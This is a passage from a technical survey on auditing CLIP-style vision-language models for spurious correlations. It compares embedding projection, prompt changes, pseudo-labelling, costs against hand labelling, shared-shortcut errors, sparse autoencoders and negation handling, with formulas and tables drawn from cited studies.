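An auditor can also leave the picture alone and remove the attribute from its embedding. Let $u$ be a vector of length 1 that represents the attribute, and let $d = t_1 - t_2$ be the difference between the text embeddings of two classes. Removing $u$ from an image embedding $x$ gives $x' = x - (x^\top u)\,u$, and the difference between the two class scores becomes

$$x'^\top d = x^\top d - (x^\top u)(u^\top d).$$

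The last term is exactly what the direction $u$ contributed to the decision. It is zero if the image has no component along $u$, or if the classifier doesn't distinguish the classes along $u$. An auditor can compute this term for every image without labels. The difficulty is finding a $u$ that represents only the attribute.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, get their directions from the images. They decompose a dataset's image embeddings into 50 directions, rotate these so that each image depends strongly on only a few, and then use text to interpret them. For Waterbirds, they wrote descriptions such as "A {bird} with a {background} background". If the descriptions that best match a direction share a background but name different birds, they treat the direction as spurious. They then rebuild each image embedding without the spurious directions.

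When Zhao and colleagues removed the directions linked to the spurious attribute from the Waterbirds embeddings, zero-shot worst-group accuracy rose from 38.1% to 60.7%. Rebuilding the embeddings from all 50 directions gave 39.0%, so the gain comes from the removal, not the rebuilding. On iWildCam, which contains wildlife photographs from fixed cameras, removing directions linked to the location raised accuracy from 6.2% to 18.8%. On CelebA, where they treated glasses as the spurious attribute, worst-group accuracy was 75.1% with removal and 74.9% with the full rebuilding. The model apparently depends little on glasses, or else the method didn't find the right directions.

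A closer control would remove the same number of randomly chosen directions, because deleting any part of an embedding can change the accuracy. If all images have about the same component along a direction, deleting that component just moves the threshold between the classes, which can help the worst group even if the direction has nothing to do with the background. Removing a direction can also delete information about the class. Ducks are usually photographed on water, so a "water" direction may carry some information about ducks.

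Lu, Chai and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, take the direction from a text query instead. Let $v_a$ be the embedding of a phrase for attribute value $a$, such as "a photo with a water background", scaled to length 1. They compute the average component $\lambda_a$ of the images with that value along $v_a$, and subtract it from each of them:

$$x \leftarrow x - \lambda_a v_a.$$

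The method moves every image with a water background by the same amount, which preserves the differences among those images. In Lu and colleagues' theoretical model, this makes it less sensitive to a badly worded phrase than deleting each image's own component. The method requires a background label for each image, and they tried it with both human labels and pseudo-labels from CLIP. They also tested the simpler change of naming the background in the class prompts. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, in percent, for three versions of CLIP.

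| Change | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.9 | 35.4 |
| Shift, with attribute labels | 71.4 | 78.8 | 53.0 |
| Shift, with pseudo-labels | 61.2 | 61.6 | 34.1 |
| Background named in the prompts | 43.5 | 10.4 | 49.8 |

With attribute labels, the shift helped all three models, which suggests that they all depend on the background. With pseudo-labels, it made the ResNet-50 slightly worse, so an auditor without attribute labels could have concluded that this model doesn't depend on the background. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model's text direction for the background doesn't line up with the corresponding direction among its images. Wrong pseudo-labels also hurt performance because they move an image along the wrong vector.

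The result also depends on how the phrase is worded. With pseudo-labels and ViT-B/32, worst-group accuracy was 56.1% when the phrase was only the background's name, and 67.6% when "A photo with a spurious feature" was added in front of it. The size of the gain is therefore a poor measure of how strongly a model depends on the attribute.

Even a large gain could come from a general change of threshold rather than from correcting for the background. The shift changes the difference between the class scores by $-\lambda_a v_a^\top d$, which is the same for every image with that background, so it has the same effect as giving each background its own threshold. Suppose that the shift lowers the "waterbird" score relative to "landbird" by 0.03 on water and by 0.01 on land. The average of 0.02 is a change of threshold that applies equally to both backgrounds, and only the remaining 0.01 in each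 direction corrects for the background. The two background phrases share most of their words, so the general change could be large. To rule out this explanation, an auditor could compare the result with the best that a single threshold for all images can achieve.

The method also applies to features other than backgrounds. In a collection of skin photographs, coloured patches appear next to some benign lesions but never next to malignant ones. The shift raised the worst-group accuracy of a biomedical version of CLIP from 42.2% to 65.9% with attribute labels and to 61.1% with pseudo-labels.

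All of these tests except the one on iWildCam report worst-group accuracy, which can't be measured without attribute labels. The iWildCam test reports overall accuracy. An auditor without attribute labels can still count how many predictions the edit changes and, with class labels, how many of these go from wrong to right.

### Changing the prompt

The easiest test adds the suspected attributes to the class prompts, for example by replacing "a photo of a waterbird" with "a photo of a waterbird in the forest". The images and their embeddings stay the same. Kim and colleagues reported that making this change with B2T's keywords raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 50.3% to 61.7%. Păduraru and colleagues did the same with several lists of attributes on a larger version of CLIP. They wrote one prompt for each attribute and gave each class the score of its best-matching prompt.

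| Source of the added attributes | Waterbirds worst group (%) | CelebA worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 72.8 |
| B2T | 48.1 | 72.8 |
| SpLiCE | 48.1 | 67.2 |
| Lg | 46.1 | 50.6 |
| WASP | 50.3 | 73.1 |

It is tempting to conclude that the model depended on the attributes and that naming them corrected the problem. But in the simplest case, naming them should have no effect at all. Suppose that text embeddings add up exactly, so that the prompt for class $c$ with attribute $b$ has the embedding $t_c + t_b$, and that both classes get the same attributes. The score of class $c$ is then

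$$\max_b\, x^\top (t_c + t_b) = x^\top t_c + \max_b\, x^\top t_b.$$

The second term is the same for both classes, so it cancels and no prediction changes. This holds even if the class names contain a strong "water" component. Any improvement must therefore come from the ways text embeddings are not additive, such as the rescaling to length 1 or how the text encoder combines words. These effects may reduce the influence of the background, but they may also just produce a better description of the birds.

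The Waterbirds results also don't distinguish good lists from bad ones. All four lists improved worst-group accuracy by 11 to 15 points, and SpLiCE's list, which is made without using any information about what a classifier has learned, did as well as B2T's. An auditor should at least compare the suspected attributes with irrelevant words. In the test by Kim and colleagues, uninformative words lowered worst-group accuracy, which makes their result more convincing than a gain alone.

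A lack of improvement is just as hard to interpret. When Lu and colleagues named the true background in the prompts, worst-group accuracy rose by 14 points for the ResNet-50 but fell from 31.9% to 10.4% for ViT-L/14 and from 47.5% to 5.8% for ALIGN, a similar model from Google. Yet ViT-L/14 gained the most from the embedding shift, so it very probably does depend on the background. Changing the prompt can improve a classifier, but an auditor can't infer from the change in accuracy whether the model used the attribute.

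### Models without a joint embedding

Many multimodal systems generate a text answer from an image and a question. They have no class weights to compare with a phrase, and providers of commercial systems usually don't give access to the internal embeddings, so an auditor can change only the image and the question.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces SpuriVerse, a benchmark for such systems. The researchers started with questions about real images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. People and a multimodal model looked for errors that a spurious correlation might explain, and the researchers then used generated counterfactual images to check whether the correlation caused the error. This left 124 different correlations, each with one real image and ten generated ones, for a total of 1,364 multiple-choice questions.

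The best of the 15 models that Yang and colleagues tested answered 37.1% of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning on generated examples of spurious correlations raised accuracy to 78.4%, and they suggest that the model learned to avoid shortcuts in general, including ones it had not seen. It could also have learned something narrower, for instance that the answer that fits the surroundings is usually wrong in this kind of question. Testing the fine-tuned model on ordinary images, where the surroundings point to the right answer, would help to distinguish between these two explanations.

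The 37.1% doesn't indicate how often such models rely on shortcuts, because the benchmark consists of cases chosen because GPT-4o got them wrong. It also describes models from 2025, which newer ones have replaced. The generated images raise the same questions as the peafowl among firemen, since an added object can also hide or shrink the object the question is about.

An auditor of a generative system can still use CLIP to find real photographs with and without a suspected attribute, then ask the system the same question about both sets. This avoids the faults of generated images, but the two sets may differ in ways other than the attribute.

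## Cost and accuracy compared with a labelled audit

In a labelled audit, a person has to judge every attribute in every image, so the work grows with the number of images multiplied by the number of attributes. With text queries, a program processes each image once and each phrase once, and comparing them takes almost no time. Text queries therefore save the most work when the list of attributes is long. However, the pseudo-labels they produce are sometimes wrong, and these errors can hide most of a real accuracy gap when one of the groups is rare.

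### A budget for 10,000 images and 20 attributes

Suppose an auditor has 10,000 images with class labels and wants to check 20 attributes. Labelling by hand takes 200,000 judgements, or about 167 hours at an assumed three seconds each.

A B2T-style audit replaces these judgements with captions. Kim and colleagues timed five captioning models on one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. The fastest, ClipCap, took 0.13 seconds per image, or about 22 minutes for 10,000 images, and the slowest, LLaVA, took 1.90 seconds per image, or about 5.3 hours. The other steps are quick. For 19,867 CelebA images, extracting keywords took 5 seconds and scoring them with CLIP took 33 seconds.

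| | Labelled audit | Text-based audit |
|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 10,000 | 10,000 (none for text-only tests) |
| Attribute labels | 200,000 | none |
| Human time for attribute labels | about 167 hours | none |
| Computation | running the audited model | the same, plus 22 minutes to 5.3 hours for captions and under a minute for scores |
| One more attribute | 10,000 judgements, or 8.3 hours | one more phrase, or a few seconds |
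| Remaining review | deciding which gaps matter | reading the keywords, checking images, deciding which gaps matter |

The remaining review is short when there are few classes. B2T returns up to 20 keywords per class, or 40 for two classes. Checking ten images per keyword at three seconds each would then take an auditor up to 20 minutes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the same review would take up to 167 hours, the same as the hand-labelling in the budget. Kim and colleagues avoided this by reviewing only the classes where CLIP performed worst.

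The comparison can also overstate the work a labelled audit requires, because not all 10,000 images need labels. Labelling a random sample of 1,000 would take 17 hours and be enough for common attributes. But a group that makes up 1% of the data would have only about ten images in the sample, too few to measure the model's accuracy on that group.

### How long a label takes

The estimate of three seconds for a yes-or-no answer about one picture is a guess, and each extra second adds about 56 hours to the total labelling time. Published figures are hard to apply here because annotation tasks differ so much. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) paid crowd workers $0.10 per task, at an average of $8 an hour, which works out at 45 seconds per task. At that pace, the 200,000 judgements would take 2,500 hours.

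Singla and Feizi's task took much longer than ticking a box. Workers looked at several sets of pictures, decided whether the highlighted part belonged to the object, to another object or to the background, rated their confidence and wrote down a reason. The 45 seconds is therefore better treated as an upper limit than as a replacement for the three-second guess. Singla and Feizi also gave every task to five workers and took the majority answer. At three seconds per answer, doing the same would raise an auditor's total from 167 hours to 833.

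The study also suggests that labelling a model's features instead of images is a cheaper way to use human judgement. Singla and Feizi examined the neurons just before an image classifier's output, each of which often responds to one visible thing, such as water. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they picked the five neurons that contributed most to the prediction and showed workers the five images that activated each neuron most strongly. The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 class-neuron pairs to be spurious. Singla and Feizi then applied each judgement to the 65 images of the class that activated the neuron most strongly. As a check, they showed workers the top five and bottom five of these images, and for 152 of the 160 pairs (95%) the majority agreed that both sets highlighted the same thing.

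With five workers per task, the main study needed 5,800 answers, or about 72 hours and $580. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the study to all 1,000 classes, for a total of 25,000 answers, or about 312 hours at the same pace. Labelling ImageNet's 1.28 million training images for a single attribute would take nearly 1,070 hours at three seconds each. The extension was less reliable for spurious features (87% passed the check) than for features of the object itself (96%).

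Singla and Feizi acknowledge that this approach works badly for attributes with no particular place in the image, such as gender. Text queries handle gender well. Human judgements also depend on the instructions. When Singla and Feizi first defined a spurious attribute as something one could remove without changing the label, workers marked limbs as spurious for dogs, because a dog is still recognisable without visible limbs.

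### Training with pseudo-labels

Robust training uses attribute labels to form the same groups as an audit, so its results give some evidence of how much accuracy is lost when pseudo-labels replace those labels. Kim and colleagues used B2T's keywords and zero-shot CLIP to assign pseudo-labels to the training images, then trained with Group DRO. They also tried this on MetaShift, a set of photographs in which cats appear mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

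| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO, pseudo-labels | Group DRO, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.6 | 90.7 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | 47.7 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
| MetaShift, rare groups at 12% | 50.0 | 74.5 | 77.8 |
| MetaShift, rare groups at 6% | 47.9 | 69.9 | 70.6 |
| MetaShift, rare groups at 1% | 37.5 | 51.6 | 52.6 |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, pseudo-labels did better than true labels by 0.8 and 0.4 points. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because the true labels contain errors, but the differences are smaller than the reported variation between runs with true labels (1.3 and 1.5 points), so they could easily be chance. On MetaShift, true labels did better by 0.7 to 3.2 points. In a version with ten classes, results with the two kinds of label differed by at most about 1.3 points, and neither was consistently better.

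Training tolerates wrong group labels better than an audit does. When Kim and colleagues added the useless keyword "face" to "man", worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell only from 90.4% to 90.0%. Group DRO only needs groups that give extra weight to roughly the right images. An audit reports the accuracy of each group, so every wrongly labelled image distorts the result directly.

Zhang and colleagues tried to repair a classifier without labelling any images for attributes. After DrML has found the slices with many errors, it continues training the classifier on sentences that describe them. They compared this with Group DRO, which they don't consider a direct competitor because it needs attribute labels, and with JTT ("just train twice"), which trains a first model and then gives extra weight to the images it got wrong. These are the accuracies on Waterbirds in percent:

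| Group | Before repair | Text-only repair | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 32.3 | 55.6 | 58.6 | 73.7 |
| Landbirds on water | 65.2 | 82.7 | 74.7 | 81.5 |
| Waterbirds on water | 95.5 | 97.0 | 92.5 | 94.7 |
| Landbirds on land | 99.8 | 98.9 | 97.6 | 94.4 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms JTT and performs similarly to Group DRO. This is true of landbirds on water, but not of waterbirds on land, the group with the worst accuracy. The figures for that group are consistent with a set of 133 images, so the method differs from JTT by only four images, which may be noise, and from Group DRO by 24. Text alone improved accuracy on that group by 23 points, compared with 41 points for attribute labels.

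### Why the benchmarks flatter text queries

The B2T results come close to showing that attribute labels are unnecessary. I expect B2T to do less well in a real audit, for several reasons related to the benchmarks.

People who already knew the spurious features wrote the prompts. For Waterbirds, Kim and colleagues used seven templates made for the dataset, with wordings like "bird on" and "fowl on", and sorted the keywords into land and water backgrounds. For CelebA, they compared "man" and "male" with an empty phrase. B2T supplied the keywords, but an auditor of an unfamiliar dataset wouldn't know to separate exactly two kinds of background.

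Tuning may also have used attribute labels. Kim and colleagues tried eight training settings and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. They don't state whether true labels or pseudo-labels defined those groups. If they used true labels, tuning required attribute labels for 1,199 validation images on Waterbirds and 19,867 on CelebA.

The Waterbirds validation set also makes the spurious feature unusually easy to find. Half of its waterbirds are on land, compared with about 5% in the training set, so B2T can extract the keyword "forest" from many misclassified images. The attributes in both benchmarks are easy to see and have everyday names.

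### How wrong pseudo-labels shrink a gap

Suppose a model classifies 95% of waterbirds on water correctly but only 50% of those on land, a gap of 45 points. There are equally many of each, and CLIP gives the wrong background to a fraction $e$ of both. Suppose also that these errors have nothing to do with whether the model classified the bird correctly. The images that CLIP labels "land" are then a mixture, with a fraction $1-e$ on land and $e$ on water. If $p_L$ and $p_W$ are the true accuracies on land and water, the measured ones are

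$$\hat p_L = (1-e)\,p_L + e\,p_W, \qquad \hat p_W = (1-e)\,p_W + e\,p_L,$$

and subtracting them gives

$$\hat p_W - \hat p_L = (1-2e)(p_W - p_L).$$

At $e = 0.2$, the measured accuracies are 86% and 59%, so the gap shrinks from 45 points to 27. At $e = 0.5$, the labels are random and the gap disappears.

Equal groups are the favourable case. In general, let $v_L$ be the share of images labelled "land" that really are on land, and $v_W$ the same for water. The factor is then $v_L + v_W - 1$ instead of $1 - 2e$. If only 5% of the waterbirds are on land, even a small error rate fills the "land" group with birds on water:

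| Error rate $e$ | Measured gap, half on land (points) | Measured gap, 5% on land (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| 0.05 | 40.5 | 22.4 |
| 0.10 | 36.0 | 14.2 |
| 0.20 | 27.0 | 7.2 |

Pseudo-labels that are 95% accurate halve the measured gap when the rare group makes up 5% of the class. Random errors can only shrink the gap, but errors that depend on the image's content can also widen or reverse it.

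### When rare images are scarce

Delzer and Bender tested correction methods when images and group labels are scarce. For most of their datasets they used only 1,000 images, with a correlation so strong that a rare group had eight training images and two validation images. They ran each method that needs group labels once with true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. SpRAy computes heatmaps of what a model responds to and clusters similar heatmaps, so that a person can identify the clusters that reflect a shortcut. It doesn't use text queries, but its labels are imperfect in the same way as labels from text queries.

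In one dataset, the model had to recognise smiles, and the shortcut was the opacity of a watermark. Only ten of the 500 non-smiling faces had an opaque watermark. SpRAy put 30 faces in this group, but only six of them (20%) belonged there. About 94% of its labels for the non-smiling class were correct, but by the formula above, errors at these rates would shrink a measured accuracy gap to about a fifth of its true size if they were random.

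The labels also took a lot of human work. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so Delzer and Bender tried many settings and then outlined the clusters by hand. They doubt that someone who didn't know the shortcut in advance could have done the same. For gender in CelebA, they got no usable labels. They know of no broadly suitable alternative to SpRAy other than labelling by hand, but CLIP pseudo-labels are an obvious candidate for an attribute with a simple name, such as gender.

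The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent before and after correction with Group DRO. In the Squares images, the model classifies the brightness of a small square, and the background brightness is the shortcut. The tissue images come from two hospitals and have a different colour cast depending on the hospital. In the follicle images, the size of an ovarian follicle correlates with its growth stage.

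| Dataset | Uncorrected | True labels | SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two rare groups | 1.8 | 50.3 | 49.0 |
| Squares, one rare group | 12.0 | 58.8 | 56.0 |
| Smiling faces, two rare groups | 7.3 | 4.8 | 40.8 |
| Tissue, one rare group | 42.1 | 75.6 | 38.6 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 59.3 |

On the tissue images, accuracy on the worst group was slightly lower after correction with SpRAy's labels than with no correction. On the smiling faces, correction with poor labels worked far better than correction with true ones, and the errors in the labels can't explain the improvement. When a rare group has two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so the choice of the final model depends heavily on luck.

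Even perfect labels helped little when there were so few rare images. For blond hair in CelebA, Group DRO with true labels raised worst-group accuracy only from 38.2% to 39.4% in one version of the dataset and from 40.6% to 43.0% in the other. It reaches about 90% on the full dataset, which has 1,387 blond men to learn from instead of eight, but the experiments also differ in the network and the training procedure.

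The most consistent method in the study, CFKD, needs no group labels. It generates edited images that change the model's prediction, and a teacher decides whether the true class has also changed. Delzer and Bender generated four edited images for each original and used a second model, trained on balanced data, as the teacher. With a human teacher, 1,000 originals would require 4,000 judgements, compared with 1,000 to label one attribute by hand. The method can correct several shortcuts at once without anyone naming them, but it doesn't save human time when there is only one shortcut.

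### Labelling a few hundred images

An auditor can use text queries to check all 20 attributes, then label about 200 randomly chosen images by hand for each attribute that looks suspicious. The labelling takes ten minutes per attribute, or 3.3 hours if all 20 look suspicious, which is 2% of the time needed for full labelling.

Comparing the hand labels with the pseudo-labels gives an estimate of $e$, with a 95% margin of about

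$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{200}}.$$

The margin is largest at $e = 0.5$, where it is 7 points. With groups of equal size, the auditor can then correct the measured gap by dividing it by $1-2e$. If the measured gap is 27 points and the estimated error rate is 20%, the corrected gap is 45 points. The margin at a 20% error rate is 5.5 points, so the true gap could plausibly be from 38 to 55 points, before allowing for noise in the measured gap.

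The correction becomes unreliable when the pseudo-labels are poor. At an error rate of 40%, a true gap of 45 points would appear as 9. The uncertainty in $e$ would then allow corrected values from 27 to 140 points, even though a gap cannot exceed 100. With labels that bad, it is better to rewrite the phrase or label more images.

For a rare group, the auditor should use the pseudo-labels to choose which images to label. If 50 of 1,000 waterbirds are on land and CLIP mislabels 20% of the images with each background, it labels 230 images "land", 40 of them correctly. A person can check all 230 in under 12 minutes and then measure the model's accuracy on those 40 without correcting for CLIP's errors. Random sampling would take about 800 judgements to find 40. The estimate from these 40 images still has a margin of error of about 15 points if the accuracy is near 50%. It also excludes the ten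 birds on land that CLIP missed, which may be the ones with the least visible background.

The auditor can also test the assumption behind the correction by hand-labelling 100 images that the model classified correctly and 100 that it got wrong, then comparing the pseudo-labels' error rates for each background between the two sets. If the rates clearly differ, dividing by $1-2e$ gives the wrong answer, and the auditor should measure accuracy on hand-labelled images instead.

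## Where text queries fail

An auditor can adjust a measured accuracy gap for wrong pseudo-labels only if the labeling errors are independent of the audited model's own errors. They are not independent when CLIP and the audited model respond to the same misleading features. Text queries also fail for properties that people rarely mention in captions, and for phrases that CLIP's text encoder represents poorly, such as negations. A phrase can also be correct and still mislead the person reading it.

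### Shared shortcuts

Most photos of ducks show water, so CLIP can learn to associate the word "water" partly with the duck itself. It would then tag some photos of ducks on land as "water", most likely those where the duck is clearest. Clear ducks are easy to recognise, so these tagging errors would probably fall mainly on images that a different classifier gets right.

Suppose a test set has 100 images of waterbirds on land and 100 of waterbirds on water. The model classifies 50 of the land images and 95 of the water images correctly, so the true accuracy gap is 45 points. CLIP tags 20 of the land images as "water" and tags the other 180 images correctly, so its tags are 90% accurate.

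If the model classified all 20 of those images correctly, the "land" group has 30 of 80 images correct (37.5%) and the "water" group has 115 of 120 (95.8%), so the measured gap is 58 points. If the model got all 20 wrong, the groups' accuracies are 62.5% and 79.2%, and the measured gap is 17 points. The table shows the measured gap, in points, for other numbers of wrong tags.

| Land images tagged "water" | Model right on all of them | Model right on half of them | Model wrong on all of them |
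|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.0 | 40.9 | 30.8 |
| 20 | 58.3 | 37.5 | 16.7 |
| 30 | 67.6 | 34.6 | 1.6 |

Random tagging errors would give roughly the results in the middle column, where the gap shrinks a little. The right-hand column could arise if dark or blurry photographs make the bird hard to recognise and the forest hard to tell from water. An auditor who knows only that 90% of the tags are correct can't tell which column applies.

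The problem is worst when CLIP tags the images for an audit of CLIP. Let $u = t_{\text{water}} - t_{\text{land}}$ and $d = t_{\text{waterbird}} - t_{\text{landbird}}$ be differences between text embeddings. With a threshold of zero, an image $x$ gets the tag "water" if $x^\top u > 0$ and the prediction "waterbird" if $x^\top d > 0$. If $u$ and $d$ pointed the same way, the tags would repeat the predictions. Every waterbird that CLIP classified correctly would be tagged "water" and every misclassified one "land", so the measured accuracy gap between the two backgrounds would be 100 points whatever its true size. An auditor can compute the cosine between $u$ and $d$ before tagging any images. A high value is a reason to check the tags by hand, but it doesn't prove that they are wrong, because it may also come from a real shortcut in the class prompts.

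LADDER, the method by Ghosh and colleagues, is open to the same problem because it tags images using the audited model's own features, mapped into the joint space. It estimated the pneumothorax classifier's accuracy on patients without chest tubes at 31%. In their experiments on correcting the classifier, the same type of model reaches 60.3% on such patients, apparently measured with recorded labels. The two figures may come from different images or decision thresholds, but tags that partly repeated the classifier's predictions would also produce a difference in this direction. An X-ray that the classifier labels healthy has features unlike those of typical pneumothorax patients, many of whom have tubes, so it may score low for "chest tube" even if a tube is visible.

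### Tagging with a second encoder

An auditor can tag the images again with an encoder that learned from different data, and look at where the two sets of tags disagree. If the encoders have error rates $e_A$ and $e_B$ and their errors are independent, the expected share of images on which they disagree is

$$e_A(1-e_B) + e_B(1-e_A).$$

If two encoders each get a binary tag wrong on 20% of images and their errors are independent, they disagree on 32% of the images. Both are wrong on 4%, so about 6% of the tags they agree on are wrong. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every image and 20% of the tags are still wrong. Agreement is therefore weak evidence of accuracy unless the auditor also estimates the error rates, for instance from 200 hand-labelled images. If the encoders disagree much less often than independent errors at those rates would predict, they share errors.

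Independent encoders are hard to find because many learned from similar collections of web images. Ghosh and colleagues applied LADDER to the same pneumothorax classifier with four different chest X-ray encoders and found chest tubes each time, so the finding is unlikely to depend on one encoder. But the four encoders could still share errors, because they all specialise in chest X-rays, where tubes often accompany pneumothorax, and all received features from the same classifier.

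When the suspected attribute is the background, a more direct remedy is to hide the bird. A segmentation program finds the bird, the auditor covers it with a plain rectangle, and CLIP tags what remains. A rectangle is safer than a cut-out because a duck's outline could still lead CLIP to tag water. This method doesn't work for gender or facial expression, because the auditor can't separate them from the face.

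### Properties that captions leave out

Captions rarely mention scanner settings, compression marks or a slight rotation, so CLIP has little chance to connect them with words. Other properties of the whole image have common names. When Parent and colleagues turned half of the TV photographs grey, their method extracted "black-and-white" from the captions. After they removed that phrase's direction from the query "expensive", grey photographs appeared in the top results about as often as in the whole pool, so the text direction corresponded well to the visual property.

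Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the case where nobody knows which property to look for. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added an artefact (a hospital's name tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a model as dependent on the artefact if adding it to images of other classes switched the prediction to the class trained with it more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time for every artefact.

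They then tested three kinds of explanation. Heatmaps highlight the parts of an image that affect the prediction. Influence functions rank training images by their effect on a prediction. TCAV measures how much a class score depends on a concept. The user defines that concept, usually with example images, so TCAV is the closest of the three to a text query.

Heatmaps highlighted the hospital tag when it was in the image, even for normal models. Their similarity to the tag's true location, where 1 means identical, was 0.47 to 0.88 for models that depended on the tag and 0.41 to 0.81 for models that didn't. TCAV gave fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but it struggled with the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only other concepts, TCAV's results looked alike for dependent and normal models. Text queries should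 have the same problem, because if the list of candidates leaves out the artefact, nothing in the results will show that it is missing.

In a user study with 200 people, Adebayo and colleagues told one randomly chosen group about possible artefacts and told the other group nothing. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings for a classifier that depended on an artefact:

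| Explanation shown | Not told about artefacts | Told about artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people somewhat more cautious even when they didn't know about artefacts, but the only people who rejected the model were those who knew about artefacts and had TCAV explanations. People shown influence functions also gave a normal model a median rating of 3, so influence functions seem to have made people cautious regardless of the model.

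*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It proposes a way to compare types of explanation when the artefact is unknown, and argues that some may be effective. Neither work tests text queries, which could do better on a property that captions mention. Blur may be such a property, since Parent and colleagues used a captioner that described a man in front of a "blurry background".

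An auditor can often detect artefacts from the recording process using information stored with the image. Ghosh and colleagues gave a language model the headers of mammogram files, which record technical settings. The model proposed the photometric interpretation as a candidate. This setting specifies whether low pixel values are dark or light, and the classifier's accuracy differed by 10 points between its two values. A caption would be unlikely to reveal this. File headers can also record the scanner, image size and compression type, and an auditor can compare accuracy across their values without a text query.

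### Features learned from the images

A sparse autoencoder learns directions, or features, from image embeddings, so an auditor can test a feature without naming it. The auditor ranks images by how strongly the feature is active, then uses class labels to compare the model's accuracy at the top and bottom of the ranking. This method can also find features that are active only for images, such as the one for badly cropped pictures that Dhimoïla and colleagues found. A text query should have difficulty detecting these because texts barely activate them.

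The auditor still needs words, though, to tell other people what a feature means. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) names each feature with the words that activate it most strongly, chosen from a vocabulary of 98,619. For most features, the top words and top images had similar meanings. But one feature responded to pictures of British currency, buildings and food, while its top words were mainly city names. An auditor who read only the words could have thought that it detected city scenes.

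*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also names features with CLIP's joint space. The named features include textures, colours, groups of three and particular countries, so some go beyond the objects a word list would usually include. The method found 140 valid concepts in one autoencoder, but such autoencoders typically have thousands of features, so most probably remained without a reliable name. If CLIP confuses water with ducks, a name from its text encoder can be wrong in the same way.

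A language model can instead look at the images and describe what they have in common. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) does this to build interpretable classifiers. A language model then scores the concepts, with instructions to give high scores only to those that are "free of shortcuts", so descriptions of the background should score low. This makes sense for a classifier, but an auditor would have to reverse the instruction to avoid discarding the features they were looking for.

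The features also depend on how the autoencoder was trained. Small changes in the number of features, the sparsity or the random starting point can produce very different features that reconstruct the embeddings about equally well (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025, *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*). Automatic interpretability scores don't show which set is right, because random directions can score similarly. Rocchi and colleagues propose checking whether a few learned features can together reproduce concepts people have already labelled.

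An auditor could apply this check to an attribute that is easy to label, such as indoor and outdoor scenes. If the autoencoder misses that attribute, the auditor has little reason to trust its stranger features. Passing the check doesn't guarantee that the other features are real, so the auditor could also train several autoencoders and keep the features that recur. An autoencoder on CLIP embeddings also can't recover a property that CLIP's image encoder discards. For faint marks that only the audited model might use, it is better to train the autoencoder on that model's own features.

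### Negation and opposites

A query like "a bird with no lake nearby" often retrieves images of birds near lakes. *Not Just What's There* (2026) attributes this to an affirmation bias (a tendency to treat the negated object as present) and to the scarcity of negation in CLIP's training data. At most 0.7% of captions contain a negation, because people usually describe what a picture shows.

CLIP's text encoder doesn't simply ignore the negation. Quantmeyer (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, located parts of the encoder that process it, but also pointed out limitations in the benchmark used for the study. The difference that the word "no" makes to the embedding may just be too small. In this invented example, the negated phrase has nearly the same cosines as the positive one:

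| Image | "a bird near a lake" | "a bird with no lake nearby" | Negated minus positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird on a lake | 0.27 | 0.26 | −0.01 |
| Bird in a forest | 0.20 | 0.21 | +0.01 |

The negated query alone wrongly ranks the bird on the lake first. Subtracting the positive query gives the right order, but the two images' scores differ by only 0.02, which noise could easily hide.

Leaving the negation out of the query is safer. The auditor scores the images for "a bird near a lake" and treats the lowest-scoring ones as having no lake. Ghosh and colleagues use this approach in LADDER. The lowest-scoring images may show forests, skies or living rooms, so anyone interested in forests still needs a query for forests.

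*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) introduced NegBench, a benchmark that tests for this weakness. The researchers listed the objects in each image and used a language model to suggest plausible objects that might be absent. Where the dataset had no complete record of objects, they used a detector to check that the suggested objects were absent. They then generated captions from templates and used a language model to rephrase them. In one task, the model retrieves images that contain one thing but not another, and succeeds if a correct image is among its top five results. In the other, it chooses between descriptions that differ only in what they affirm or deny. An auditor who must use negated queries could build a small version of the second task from their own images.

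Several methods fine-tune CLIP's text encoder on captions with negation, but *Not Just What's There* warns that this can overwrite what the encoder learned in pretraining and make it worse on other kinds of data. The paper proposes CLIPGlasses, an add-on that leaves CLIP's parameters unchanged. Keeping the parameters fixed matters when auditing CLIP itself, because fine-tuning the encoder changes the model being tested.

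Opposites cause a related problem because, as Bhalla and colleagues found, antonyms aren't opposite vectors in CLIP's space. If the embeddings of two contrasting phrases have cosine $c$, the distance between them is

$$\lVert t_a - t_0 \rVert = \sqrt{2 - 2c}.$$

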